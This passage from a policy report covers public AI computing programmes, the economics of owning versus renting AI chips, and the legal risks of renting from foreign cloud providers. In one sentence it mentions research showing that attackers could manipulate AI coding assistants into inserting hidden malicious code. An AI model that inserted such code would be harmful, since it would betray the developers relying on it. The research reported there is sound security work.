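Newer machines have since filled part of the gap. The January 2026 slides list 1,360 federally supported chips of the H100's generation and at least 904 A100s. If an A100 counts as half an H100, a ratio taken from the model request for 50,000 hours, those chips equal about 1,800 H100s. The total would be nearly 2,100 if the list omits the latest additions at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Older and more specialised chips would add a little more. But the programme shares many of these machines with other research.

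The largest companies have far more chips. Meta said in 2024 that it would buy over 350,000 H100s by the end of that year. SK Telecom used far fewer for the South Korean model described earlier, training it on at most 1,536 H200s for about 73 days. That cluster, used for a single model, was still nearly as large as the whole pool of H100s and A100s on the NAIRR list. The run took up to 2.7 million chip-hours. Delta and DeltaAI, two of the main machines in the American programme, provide the equivalent of 2.6 million hours a year on the slower A100, shared among all their NAIRR projects.

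Nagar and Eaves (2025) conclude in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that American programmes of this kind are too small for the needs of large universities, let alone non-profits and other public bodies. They rely on CSET's figure of 5,000 H100s, but Summit had been due to close ten months earlier, so the shortage was probably worse than they realised.

How much this matters depends on what researchers want to do. Davies and Vipra (2024) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts for *Mapping global approaches to public compute* and heard that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters for development work. NAIRR can meet such needs. The request for 50,000 hours would occupy 50 chips for about six weeks. A university group studying how the largest models behave during training would need more than the programme could give any one team, and Antypas suggests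 that projects that large may need consortia.

### The gap between universities and companies

In *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*, Antypas (2024) quotes a researcher who said of their group's computing, "We barely have enough to train the smallest models." Another wanted only computing, while a third was just starting to use AI and needed a lot of guidance. According to the American Institute of Physics, Georgia Tech's head of research told Congress that even that university found it hard to keep up with demand, though it spends about $200 million a year on AI-related research.

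These statements come from people asking for money, and they don't measure the gap. Application numbers are somewhat better evidence. The first call drew more than 150 requests, and NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 supported projects in May 2024 (Dillon, 2024, *National AI Researchers Have the Chance to Access San Diego Supercomputer Center Resources*). By April 2025 the programme had received over 600 requests and approved 350 projects. Demand exceeded what the programme approved, though some requests may still have been under review and others may have been weak. Free computing would also attract applicants who could have managed without it.

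### What users did with it

NSF counted over 400 research teams by September 2025, over 600 teams and 6,000 students by early 2026, and over 800 projects by September 2026. A three-month trial counts the same as a year on hundreds of chips, so these totals are a poor measure of how much computing researchers used.

The published examples are varied. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. Cornell researchers built a simulated world of ropes and found that AI models could untie simple knots but did worse as the knots became more complex. Nvidia describes a Boston University system that prepares disease outbreak reports in about two minutes, which used to take experts several hours.

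Sponsors and donors picked these successes, and some of the teams might have found computing elsewhere. NSF could use its own records to test whether the credits mattered, by comparing teams that narrowly won an allocation with teams that narrowly missed one. If the unsuccessful teams published similar work a year later, the credits would have made less difference than these successes suggest.

### An operations centre without chips

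The pilot was due to end in January 2026. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a five-year, $35 million NSF award to run a permanent NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The new centre will operate a single web portal, coordinate the suppliers, train and support users, and take over suitable functions from the pilot.

None of the $35 million is for research computing. Under the terms in NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the centre will not receive funds to buy or operate the hardware behind researchers' projects, and it may not run competitions to choose and fund new resources. At the price of the San Diego upgrade, $35 million would have bought about 900 H100s with storage and two years of support.

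Coordination still has value in a programme with more than 25 private partners and a dozen or so public machines, each with its own rules. Antypas lists constant contact between partners and users among the main lessons of the first year. But the centre has no budget to replace a donor that leaves. It will depend on agencies and companies for capacity, including a new NSF-funded supercomputing facility in Texas. The facility has total funding of about $457 million and is due to begin operating in fiscal year 2027. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years, and further money depends on that review and on NSF's priorities and funds.

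### Discounts in China and India

Chinese cities offer vouchers that cut the cost of computing by 40 to 50 percent for AI start-ups and research, with conditions that vary by place, according to Davies and Vipra. By late 2024, India had set aside $600 million to subsidise access to AI chips for companies, start-ups and universities. It forbids users to resell the subsidised chip-hours, which they could otherwise do at a profit. Nagar and Eaves describe an online marketplace where Indian researchers, students and entrepreneurs can find computing, but they considered the programme to be at an early stage in August 2025.

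A discount favours different users than a free allocation does. If a chip-hour costs $2, the 50,000-hour project would cost $100,000, and a team with a half-price voucher would still have to find $50,000. A start-up with investors may do that easily, while a university group may not be able to. But users who pay half the bill have a reason not to waste hours, and the government doesn't need a committee to judge every project.

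Vouchers also work poorly in a shortage, because they increase demand for chips but not supply. If a cloud company can already rent out everything it has, it may raise its prices and keep part of the subsidy. The government could cap the price, but providers might then prefer customers who pay the full rate. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) warns that such subsidies may simply enrich incumbent companies and cannot by themselves reduce a country's dependence on foreign suppliers, but still considers them useful for supporting research, smaller firms and a domestic AI industry. Vouchers can serve these access goals when the market has spare chips.

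### Avoiding stranded hardware

With credits, the government doesn't have to guess which chips researchers will want in five years. Summit, a supercomputer with more than 27,500 older-generation processors, supplied most of the NAIRR pilot's capacity at the start, yet it was due to close within the year. A government that rents can move to newer chips when its contract ends and leave the old ones with the cloud company. It can also try several designs at once. NAIRR users have had access to at least five kinds of specialised AI hardware besides ordinary Nvidia chips, and few universities could justify buying all of them for experiments.

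Cloud credits are flexible, but nothing remains when they expire, whereas an owned machine can keep running after a budget cut as long as someone pays for power and staff. The American programme has avoided the worst of this because it had public supercomputers to fall back on when donated cloud access paused. A country that copied only the donated credits would not have had that fallback.

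## When does owning computers cost less than renting them?

Whether owning computers costs less than renting them depends mostly on how heavily the machines would be used and what the same chips would cost to rent. A government-owned machine will outlast any cloud credit, but it costs nearly as much idle as in use, whereas a renter on a short contract can stop paying once the work is done.

### The break-even rule

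Let C be the yearly cost of owning one chip. It has two parts:

C = K / L + R

K is the purchase price, including the chip's share of the server, the network and installation. L is the number of years the owner expects to use the chip. R is the yearly running cost, which covers power, cooling, space, repairs and staff.

A year has 8,760 hours. If U is the chip's utilisation (the share of those hours in which it does useful work), the owner gets 8,760 × U hours of work a year. Renting the same hours at a price of P per chip-hour would cost 8,760 × U × P. Owning is cheaper when that rental bill is larger than C, which means when

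U > C / (8,760 × P)

The right-hand side is the break-even utilisation. A government that expects to keep its chips busier than that should buy, if cost is all that matters to it.

Take an illustrative chip that costs $40,000 installed, lasts four years and needs $4,000 a year to run. It costs $10,000 + $4,000 = $14,000 a year. At a rental price of $3 an hour, a full year would cost $26,280, so the break-even utilisation is 14,000 / 26,280, or 53 percent. An owner who keeps the chip 80 percent busy pays about $2 for each useful hour, and one who manages only 40 percent pays $4. Other rental prices and lifetimes give these break-even points:

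| Rental price per chip-hour | Three-year life | Four-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 99% | 80% | 61% |
| $3 | 66% | 53% | 41% |
| $5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |

The purchase price in the example is realistic for an H100. The San Diego supercomputer upgrade described earlier cost about $39,000 per chip, including storage and two years of support.

### What chips rent for now

An H100 has no single rental price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two figures for mid-October: a median of $3.53 among advertised prices, and $2.74 in actual transactions with neoclouds, the newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Amazon's prices were higher still in 2025, when Sochat and Milroy (2025), in *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models*, looked up the rate for a server that holds eight H100s. It cost $55.04 to $92.46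 an hour on demand, or $31.46 if the customer reserved it in advance. For the illustrative chip, these prices lead to very different answers:

| Price used for one H100 | Per chip-hour | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, on demand, 2025 | $6.88–11.56 | 14–23% |
| Amazon, reserved in advance, 2025 | $3.93 | 41% |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | 45% |
| Neocloud transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | 58% |

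A ministry that compares the cost of its own data centre with Amazon's on-demand price will nearly always conclude that it should build. If it could rent at the neocloud price, it would need to keep its own chips busy well over half the time for owning to cost less.

Prices for the newer B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, have moved much more. They fell from about $3.20 an hour to $2.80 during 2025, according to TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*, which draws on the Financial Times. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that chips were very hard to find in early 2026. The investor Tunguz noted that the B200 price on an index kept by Ornn, a market-data company, rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later.

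Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, reports that Ornn's figure rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December. SemiAnalysis's figure for the same chip rose from $5.52 to $6.62. One reason for the gap may be that SemiAnalysis includes surveys of contract prices, as described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, and contract prices have risen more slowly than spot prices, which are for immediate use. According to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, spot rents for the B200 rose 28 percent between May and November, while rents rose 22 percent on 12-month contracts and 14 percent on 24-month contracts.

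At these prices a cloud company recovers the cost of a chip in about nine months, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网, in *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). Nine months of constant rental at Ornn's price brings in about $59,000. Suppose, then, that a B200 costs $60,000 installed, lasts four years and needs $6,000 a year to run, or $21,000 a year in total. At the December price on Ornn's index, owning breaks even with renting if the chip is in use 27 percent of the time. At the March price the break-even point was 104 percent, so owning would have cost more than renting even if the chip had never stopped.

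P should be the average rent the government expects to avoid over the chip's four-year life, rather than either month's price. If the rent starts at $8.92 and falls by 30 percent each year, the average is $5.65 and break-even rises to 42 percent. If the rent halves each year, break-even is 57 percent. The smaller rise in 24-month contract prices suggests that buyers and sellers expect at least part of this year's increase to fade.

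For governments that only want to use existing models, renting or buying chips may be the wrong comparison, because they can pay a model provider by the token, a fragment of text. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic had made token prices plunge in 2026, even as chip rents rose. He also argues that providers are far from sustained profits, so a ministry should not assume that tokens will stay this cheap.

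### What public computing centres have found

Several American research institutions have compared the cost of owning their machines with the cost of renting from commercial clouds. All of them found that renting cost more, by a factor of about two to twelve. Most of these comparisons are several years old, and most use the clouds' published prices.

Chang, Hood and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Suitability of Commercial Clouds for NASA’s High Performance Computing Applications*, ran a set of small benchmark programs and six full scientific applications on NASA's supercomputers and on two commercial clouds, Amazon and Penguin. They counted the full cost of NASA's machines, including staff, power and a yearly share of the $30 million building. For the clouds, they counted only computing, at published rates with publicly known discounts, and left out storage, network and support. Amazon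 still cost 5.8 to 12 times as much as NASA's machines for the benchmarks and at least 1.9 times as much for the full applications. Penguin cost about five times as much for both.

Those ratios are of little use for judging AI chips today. The tests used ordinary processors, and the team thought the biggest differences came from Amazon's slow links between servers, which carried 10 to 25 gigabits a second, compared with 56 to 100 at NASA. Amazon has since offered AI servers with 400-gigabit links. Even in 2018, the team suggested that renting might be the better choice for machine learning, because NASA would not keep its own AI chips busy enough to reach the break-even point.

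A study from Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US physics centre, is more relevant here because it covers AI chips. *Financial Case Study on the Use of Cloud Resources in HEP Computing*, by Misawa, Hollowell and colleagues, compared what the laboratory paid for a cluster of Nvidia A100s with Amazon's published prices in 2023. Amazon's nearest equivalent cost about four times as much with a three-year reservation. It cost more than 2.5 times as much with spot capacity, which the provider can take back at any moment, and that figure excludes the cost of interrupted work. For ordinary processors, Amazon cost about six times as much. The cloud was cheaper only for researchers' home directories, where Amazon could move rarely used files to slower disks and on-site storage cost over twice as much.

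The team assumed that every chip would be busy every hour for five years. It left out the cost of the data-centre building, which the laboratory already had, and the labour cost of looking after the hardware, which it judged small at Brookhaven's scale. It also left out Amazon's charges for moving data out of its cloud, which makes renting look cheaper than it is.

Misawa and colleagues assumed full use, so the break-even point can be calculated from their ratio. If renting costs four times as much as owning for chips that are always busy, the two cost the same for chips that are busy a quarter of the time. On Brookhaven's figures, owning cost the laboratory less than a reservation if its chips were busy more than 25 percent of the time, and less than spot prices if they were busy more than 40 percent of the time. A government that had to add a building and more staff would need higher utilisation.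 If these raised the cost of owning by half, the break-even points would be 38 and 60 percent.

The largest figure in the American policy debate comes from Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023), in which the institute's policy director, Russell Wald, said that federal computing was seven times cheaper than subsidised cloud credits "under continuous use". By the same conversion, that implies a break-even utilisation of 14 percent. Wald did not list the prices or costs behind the ratio, which predates the current rental market. Stanford HAI had itself proposed the blueprint for the national resource. Wald advised relying on cloud providers at first and then moving towards federal machines.

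University studies count costs more fully. Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research*, review work showing that one university would have paid three times as much to outsource its computing as to run its own supercomputer, though that figure dates from 2018. Their method adds up purchase, maintenance, administrators' salaries, power and space, then compares the total with the cloud price of the hours researchers used. This correctly counts idle time against the owner. They also cite estimates that the US government would have paid two to three times as much to buy services from companies as from universities. One of these estimates covers user support and management, so it is weak evidence about the price of chip-hours. Most of the team work at university computing centres that would lose from outsourcing.

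The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* estimates that renting the 810,100 chip-hours its cluster has delivered so far in 2026 would have cost $2.7 million at on-demand list rates, or $3.33 per chip-hour. The university warns that this figure is not a saving, because a real customer would have negotiated a discount or used spot capacity. The estimate also omits the cost of the cluster's staff, power and buildings, and the data-transfer charges a cloud customer would have paid.

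These studies make a good case that an institution with a data centre, experienced staff and steady work should not pay a hyperscaler's list price, but they do not show that owning is several times cheaper than the best rent available. At October's transaction price, renting an H100 for a full year costs about $24,000, or 1.7 times the $14,000 in the illustrative example. A saving of that size is still worth having, but it is easier to lose to poor utilisation or an expensive building than a sevenfold saving would be.

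### Discounts, staff, power and borrowing

Large customers rarely pay list prices. In Sochat and Milroy's example, reserving in advance cut the lowest on-demand price by 43 percent, and they report savings of nearly 90 percent on spot capacity. Public bodies can also buy together. The US National Institutes of Health arranged cloud discounts that served more than 2,700 academic and medical institutions, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Lessons Learned from Federal Use of Cloud Computing to Support Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

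Customers who commit to renting a server in advance get a discount but give up some of the flexibility that made renting attractive. They pay for the reserved server whether or not they use it. At $31.46 an hour reserved and $55.04 on demand, reserving costs less only if the customer uses the server for more than 57 percent of the reserved hours.

*Staff* costs depend heavily on scale. If a cluster of 100 chips needs three administrators at $150,000 each per year, including benefits, they cost $4,500 per chip per year, more than the entire running cost in the first example. If 20 administrators can look after 5,000 chips, the cost is $600 per chip. Snapp-Childs and colleagues accept that a very small institution may be right to rely on desktop computers and the cloud, because it cannot hire and keep the people it would need. They also warn that renting can hide staff costs. If a university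 cuts its computing support, researchers and laboratory staff take over the work and usually do it less efficiently.

Power affects the cost of owning computers less than the public debate might suggest. A chip's yearly electricity cost is the power drawn by the chip and its share of the server, multiplied by the building's overhead for cooling, the price of electricity and the hours in a year. With an illustrative draw of one kilowatt and an overhead factor of 1.3, the yearly cost is $1,139 at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and $2,847 at 25 cents. If renting the chip costs $3 an hour, the difference raises break-even utilisation by 6.5 percentage points.

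The simple formula ignores the cost of borrowing the $40,000. If the government borrows the money at 4 percent and repays it in equal instalments over four years, it pays $11,020 a year instead of $10,000. Break-even at a $3 rent then rises from 53 to 57 percent. At 12 percent interest, it is 65 percent. A rental price already includes the cloud company's financing costs, so a rich country that can borrow more cheaply than the company has an advantage as an owner. A poor country may have to borrow at a higher rate than the company, which would put it at a disadvantage. Phillips expects rising borrowing costs to make AI more expensive for everyone.

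*Data-transfer fees* favour owning. Cloud companies usually charge for each gigabyte that a customer moves out, and Sochat and Milroy cite estimates that the price is 3.5 to 80 times what the bandwidth costs. At an illustrative nine cents a gigabyte, moving out 100 terabytes costs $9,000, the same as 3,000 chip-hours at $3 each. The fee matters a great deal for a weather service or a genomics institute whose users keep downloading large files, but hardly at all for a project that uploads text and downloads a finished model. The National Science and Technology Council found that US agencies reported the cost of storing and accessing data as a common problem with their early cloud projects.

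### Steady work and bursts

Average utilisation can be a misleading guide for a government whose demand rises and falls. Suppose a research agency needs 20 chips for nine months of the year and 100 for the other three. Renting them all at $3 an hour would cost about $1.05 million a year. Buying 100 of the $14,000-a-year chips would cost $1.4 million, and they would be busy only 40 percent of the time. Buying 20, keeping them busy all year, and renting the other 80 for three months would cost about $806,000, which is less than renting or buying them all.

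The break-even rule therefore applies to each additional chip. The twentieth chip in this example is always busy and worth buying, but the twenty-first would be used for only a quarter of the year. Snapp-Childs and colleagues describe universities doing much the same, using their own clusters for routine work and the cloud for sudden peaks, unusual hardware and regulated data such as medical records.

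A mixed arrangement works only if rented chips are available when demand peaks, and in a shortage they may not be. Sochat and Milroy describe a test in which a cloud provider could supply only some of the servers requested. The customer ran up $4,000 in charges for those servers while waiting for the rest, which never came. Scientific projects often need many chips at once for a short run, so part of an order may be useless. An agency with a deadline might reasonably own more chips than the formula recommends.

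When an owned cluster is nearly always full, new jobs have to queue. A centre that reports 95 percent utilisation has a low cost per chip-hour partly because its researchers wait, and the formula does not include the value of their time.

### How long a chip stays useful

The lifetime L is the hardest number to estimate. A chip can run for many years, but it loses value as newer chips do the same work for less. Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years, so at least one will probably arrive during a four-year plan.

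Suppose a new chip does three times the work of the old one and rents for $5 an hour. An hour on the old chip is then worth only $1.67. At that price, buying the old chip breaks even only if it is busy 96 percent of the time. But an owner who has already spent the $40,000 should compare the rent only with the $4,000 running cost. Keeping the old chip is then better than scrapping it if it is busy more than 27 percent of the time, even if the purchase turned out badly.

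The H100 has held its value better than that example assumes. Nvidia introduced it in 2022, and customers were still paying $2.74 an hour for one in October 2026, which supports a useful life of four years or more. But rents were high partly because chips were scarce, and the H100 might have lost value faster with more supply. Misawa and colleagues point out that a laboratory can keep equipment beyond five years at roughly the same running cost if it accepts that older machines fail more often and use more power and space than new ones.

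Renting moves most of this risk to the cloud company. The National Science and Technology Council listed constant hardware renewal among the main benefits US agencies got from the cloud, along with faster access to specialised chips than buying would have given them. The provider charges for taking the risk, and a customer who signs a three-year contract for a specific chip still bears much of it.

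### When prices move

Rising prices hurt renters most when they have short contracts and fixed budgets. With $10 million, a public agency could have rented 4.3 million B200-hours at Ornn's price in early March, but only 1.1 million in December. It would have had to find more money or cut its computing by about three-quarters.

An owner is protected when rents rise but loses when rents fall or its users leave. Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* in late November, described Anthropic returning rented chips while SpaceX cut the rent on its Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden surplus in the same weeks.

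The rental indexes show a calmer market. Ornn recorded a single small dip in rents after new US limits on Chinese customers' remote use of advanced chips, according to Сизов. The head of one neocloud estimated that the limits might free a gigawatt of computing, which he considered a lot but not enough to cause a glut. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the more powerful B300 at $10.85 in the week to 28 November. SpaceX's new rent is close to the B300 figure, so it may have been charging more than the market would pay before the cut. A few weeks of conflicting data are not enough to tell whether rents have peaked.

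An owner's chips can also sit idle before the data centre is ready to run them. 中财网 reports that investors worry chips will arrive faster than data centres can install them. If the chips in the first example waited a year for power and still became outdated on schedule, they would have three working years instead of four. At a $3 rent, that delay alone would raise break-even utilisation from 53 to 66 percent. A government that wants to rent now and build later therefore has good reason to order chips only when it is sure of the power supply.

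Long leases carry the same risk of idle computers as ownership. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* suggests that several start-ups committed to more capacity than they could use and are now looking for others to rent it. A government could also lower its costs by renting out spare chips, whether it owned or leased them. But it would probably have the most to spare when other owners did too, and would then have to accept a low rent.

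## What control does a country give up when it rents from a foreign company?

A foreign provider has to obey its own government, so it cannot fully promise that rented machines will stay available or that the customer's files will stay private, though price comparisons assume both. A foreign court or agency may obtain the customer's data, the provider may suspend a service the customer already uses, or the customer may be refused new chips and models. Each risk comes from a different law, so a safeguard against one may not protect against another. American law matters most because American companies run so much of the capacity that other countries rent.

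| Risk | Main American legal power | Who acts | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of data | Stored Communications Act, as amended by the CLOUD Act | Prosecutors, with a court's approval | Warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, 2013 |
| Suspension of a service | Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president and the Treasury | International Criminal Court prosecutor's Microsoft account, 2025 |
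| Refusal of new chips or models | Export controls | The Department of Commerce | Two Anthropic models, June 2026 |

### Services and models withdrawn

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague, starting with its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies may not serve a sanctioned person without a licence. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected but said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

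Sanctions by any other government can have the same effect if the provider decides to follow them. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's services in India, though India had no such sanctions, and restored them within days after the refiner went to court in Delhi.

The clearest refusal so far concerned AI models. On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the law firm William Fry's briefing *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. European customers lost access overnight, with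 no notice and no way to appeal. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding that it expected to resolve, and it has since released a newer version of Fable to the public.

A foreign company can refuse a country without a legal order to do so. OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK data-centre project on its own initiative, which Meinhardt and colleagues call a sharp blow to Britain's plans for sovereign AI. Being refused chips also harms a country more slowly than having a service suspended. The wait for American export approval delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer but didn't interrupt any service the country was already using.

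### The CLOUD Act, step by step

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act grew out of a drug investigation. In 2013 a New York judge issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the act in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case. Prosecutors then obtained a new warrant under the act, and the Supreme Court dismissed the old case as moot.

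An order now works like this:

1. Investigators in a criminal case ask a court for an order under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. To read emails or files they normally need a warrant, so they must show a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Subscriber details require less.
2. They serve the order on the provider, which must be under US jurisdiction. That includes every American cloud company and can include a foreign one that does enough business in the United States.
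3. The provider must hand over whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers stand. The CLOUD Act added the part about location. A court can find that an American parent controls data held by its European subsidiary.
4. The provider can object. The act lets it ask the judge to cancel or narrow an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure could break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, and the EU opened negotiations in 2019. For other countries' laws, the provider has to rely on an older and less certain court doctrine.
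5. If the judge upholds the order, the provider must comply or face penalties for contempt. A court can also forbid it to tell the customer.

The CLOUD Act does not let officials log in to a foreign data centre, collect data in bulk or order a service to stop. It also does not require providers to decrypt files, so a company that never held the keys can hand over only encrypted data. Espionage falls under other laws, such as section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which US intelligence agencies have used to collect foreigners' communications from American providers without individual warrants. For a ministry that mainly fears spying, section 702 is a greater concern than the CLOUD Act.

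An American order may require a cloud provider to hand over data that European law forbids it to transfer. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a foreign court order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty for sharing evidence. The other grounds for a transfer are narrow. If none applies, the provider must choose between contempt of court in the United States and a European fine of up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

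This conflict seems to arise rarely for government customers. A senior lawyer at Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that French data had never gone to American authorities without French consent, but that he could not guarantee it never would. Amazon has said that since it began reporting in 2020 it has given the US government no content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. Both companies have an interest in saying this, and a secrecy order could hide an exception. Still, a government that rents computing for AI probably has more reason to fear that service will be suspended or refused than to fear a prosecutor's warrant.

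### Two governments, one data centre

A renter can face claims from two governments at once, one based on the data centre's location and the other on the operator's nationality. Suppose a Kenyan ministry rents chips from Amazon in Dublin. Irish and EU law apply to the building and the work done there, while US law applies to Amazon. If the ministry moved its work to an Amazon server in Nairobi, Ireland would no longer have a claim, but the United States still would.

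A European provider avoids American demands for data only if it has little business in the United States. Other countries also demand data that companies store abroad. In 2024 an Ontario court ordered the French company OVHcloud, which has a Canadian subsidiary, to give Canadian police data that it stored in France, Britain and Australia. French law forbids companies from handing over such data outside official channels.

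*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) distinguishes data localisation from data sovereignty. Localisation means storing data inside the country, which a foreign company can do while still managing the data. Sovereignty, as the paper defines it, also requires control over the technology that stores and processes the data. Having the data centre on its territory still gives the state some power, since it can inspect the building, fine the operator and, in an emergency, send in the police. But the police could not keep the cloud running without the company's engineers and software.

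### Three kinds of sovereign cloud

Meinhardt and colleagues sort the hyperscalers' sovereign clouds into three kinds, all of which cost more and are harder to run than an ordinary cloud.

In the simplest kind, *the hyperscaler still owns and operates everything* but adds technical controls. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, for instance, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw access at any time. This can make a CLOUD Act order nearly useless for obtaining stored files, but it protects AI work less well because a chip normally has to decrypt data before computing with it. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the processor, though the customer must then trust the chip's design. Microsoft and Amazon protect customers against suspension mainly by promising to contest in court any order to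 suspend their European services. They also promise to compensate customers if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the American government still has jurisdiction.

In the second kind, *a local partner operates the hyperscaler's technology*. In France, the defence and technology group Thales holds the majority of S3NS, which uses Google's cloud technology, and Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. S3NS and Bleu have both sought SecNumCloud, France's strictest cloud security qualification, which limits non-European shareholders to 24 percent each and 39 percent together. If Google neither owns S3NS nor has access to its customers' data, it has little that an American court could order it to hand over. The partner can also keep the machines running if the US government tells Google to withdraw, but without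 Google's updates the service would become outdated and less secure over time.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between these two kinds. It is physically and logically separate from Amazon's other systems, and only EU residents operate it, so it should be harder to switch off from the United States. But Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, and a US court could still decide that the American parent company controls the data. Meinhardt and colleagues say it gives customers narrower legal protection than the partner-operated clouds do.

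The third kind is *disconnected*. The equipment is in the customer's own building or another secure site, cut off from the hyperscaler's network and sometimes from the internet. Local staff with security clearance manage it. The main customers are armed forces and intelligence agencies. It protects best against both disclosure and suspension if the separation is real, but outsiders often can't check this.

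| Arrangement | Disclosure of data | Suspension | Refusal of new chips or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by the hyperscaler, with technical controls | Reduced if only the customer holds the keys | Little changed | Unchanged |
| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Slightly reduced | Reduced | Unchanged |
| Run by a local partner | Much reduced | Reduced until updates become essential | Unchanged |
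| Disconnected | Reduced most | Reduced most | Unchanged, though installed models keep working |

The last column of the table shows the weak point of every sovereign cloud. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer some protection because nobody can recall a copy already on the customer's servers. A ministry running one in June 2026 would have kept it, but would still have needed someone else's chips.

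### When logging in counts as an export

Governments designed export controls for goods, software and technical documents that cross a border. A customer who remotely uses a chip abroad receives none of these, and the US Department of Commerce has long treated rented computing time as a service rather than an export. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips they were not allowed to buy.

The United States has been closing this gap. In May 2025 the department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The recent limits on Chinese customers' remote use of advanced chips seem to go much further, given how much computing they might free. The June order on Anthropic's models restricted access by nationality rather than by country or purpose. It resembles an older American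 rule that treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it. This could explain why Anthropic's own staff lost access.

China has taken nearly the opposite approach. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk reported the same month that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

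Under the Chinese draft, a foreign ministry could keep using a restricted model that runs on servers in China, but the developer would need Beijing's permission to install that model in the ministry's own data centre. This requirement would make it harder for customers to move to a setup that China could not switch off.

### The EU's proposed cloud rules

Nine days before the American order, the European Commission presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package. *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) lists two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud and AI, and strategies for open-source software and for AI in energy. The Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is the part that deals with renting. One reason it gives for the law is that three non-EU hyperscalers hold over 70 percent of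 the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered.

Public bodies would have to assess the risks before they rent, and then choose a service at one of four assurance levels. A tourism campaign could use the lowest, while energy, health care, defence and policing would need one of the upper three, depending on how sensitive the work is, as Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) explains. The shares of work in this table are the Commission's working assumptions as William Fry reports them, with the remainder assigned to level 3:

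| Level | Main conditions | Share of public-sector work | Open to American companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU, with equipment and customer data there | About 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Staff and support also in the EU; independent audit; safeguards against a foreign owner or government | About 20% | In principle |
| 3 | Staff are EU citizens; no foreign control, except from approved countries | About 9% | Mainly through a European-controlled partner |
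| 4 | No exceptions for approved countries; provider controls all the software | About 1% | No |

The second level may be harder for American companies to meet than it looks. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a foreign-owned provider must show that its home government cannot reach customer data or disrupt the service. It must also show that its foreign owner cannot make it apply foreign sanctions that European law does not recognise. Encryption may satisfy the condition on data, but no technical measure exempts an American parent company from American sanctions law. The hyperscalers would be shut out of nearly a third of public-sector work if auditors read the sanctions condition strictly, but only about a tenth if they read it leniently.

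Even the lowest level may exclude Chinese companies, although Tech Policy Press describes it as open to them. A foreign-owned provider must guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reporting since 2021.

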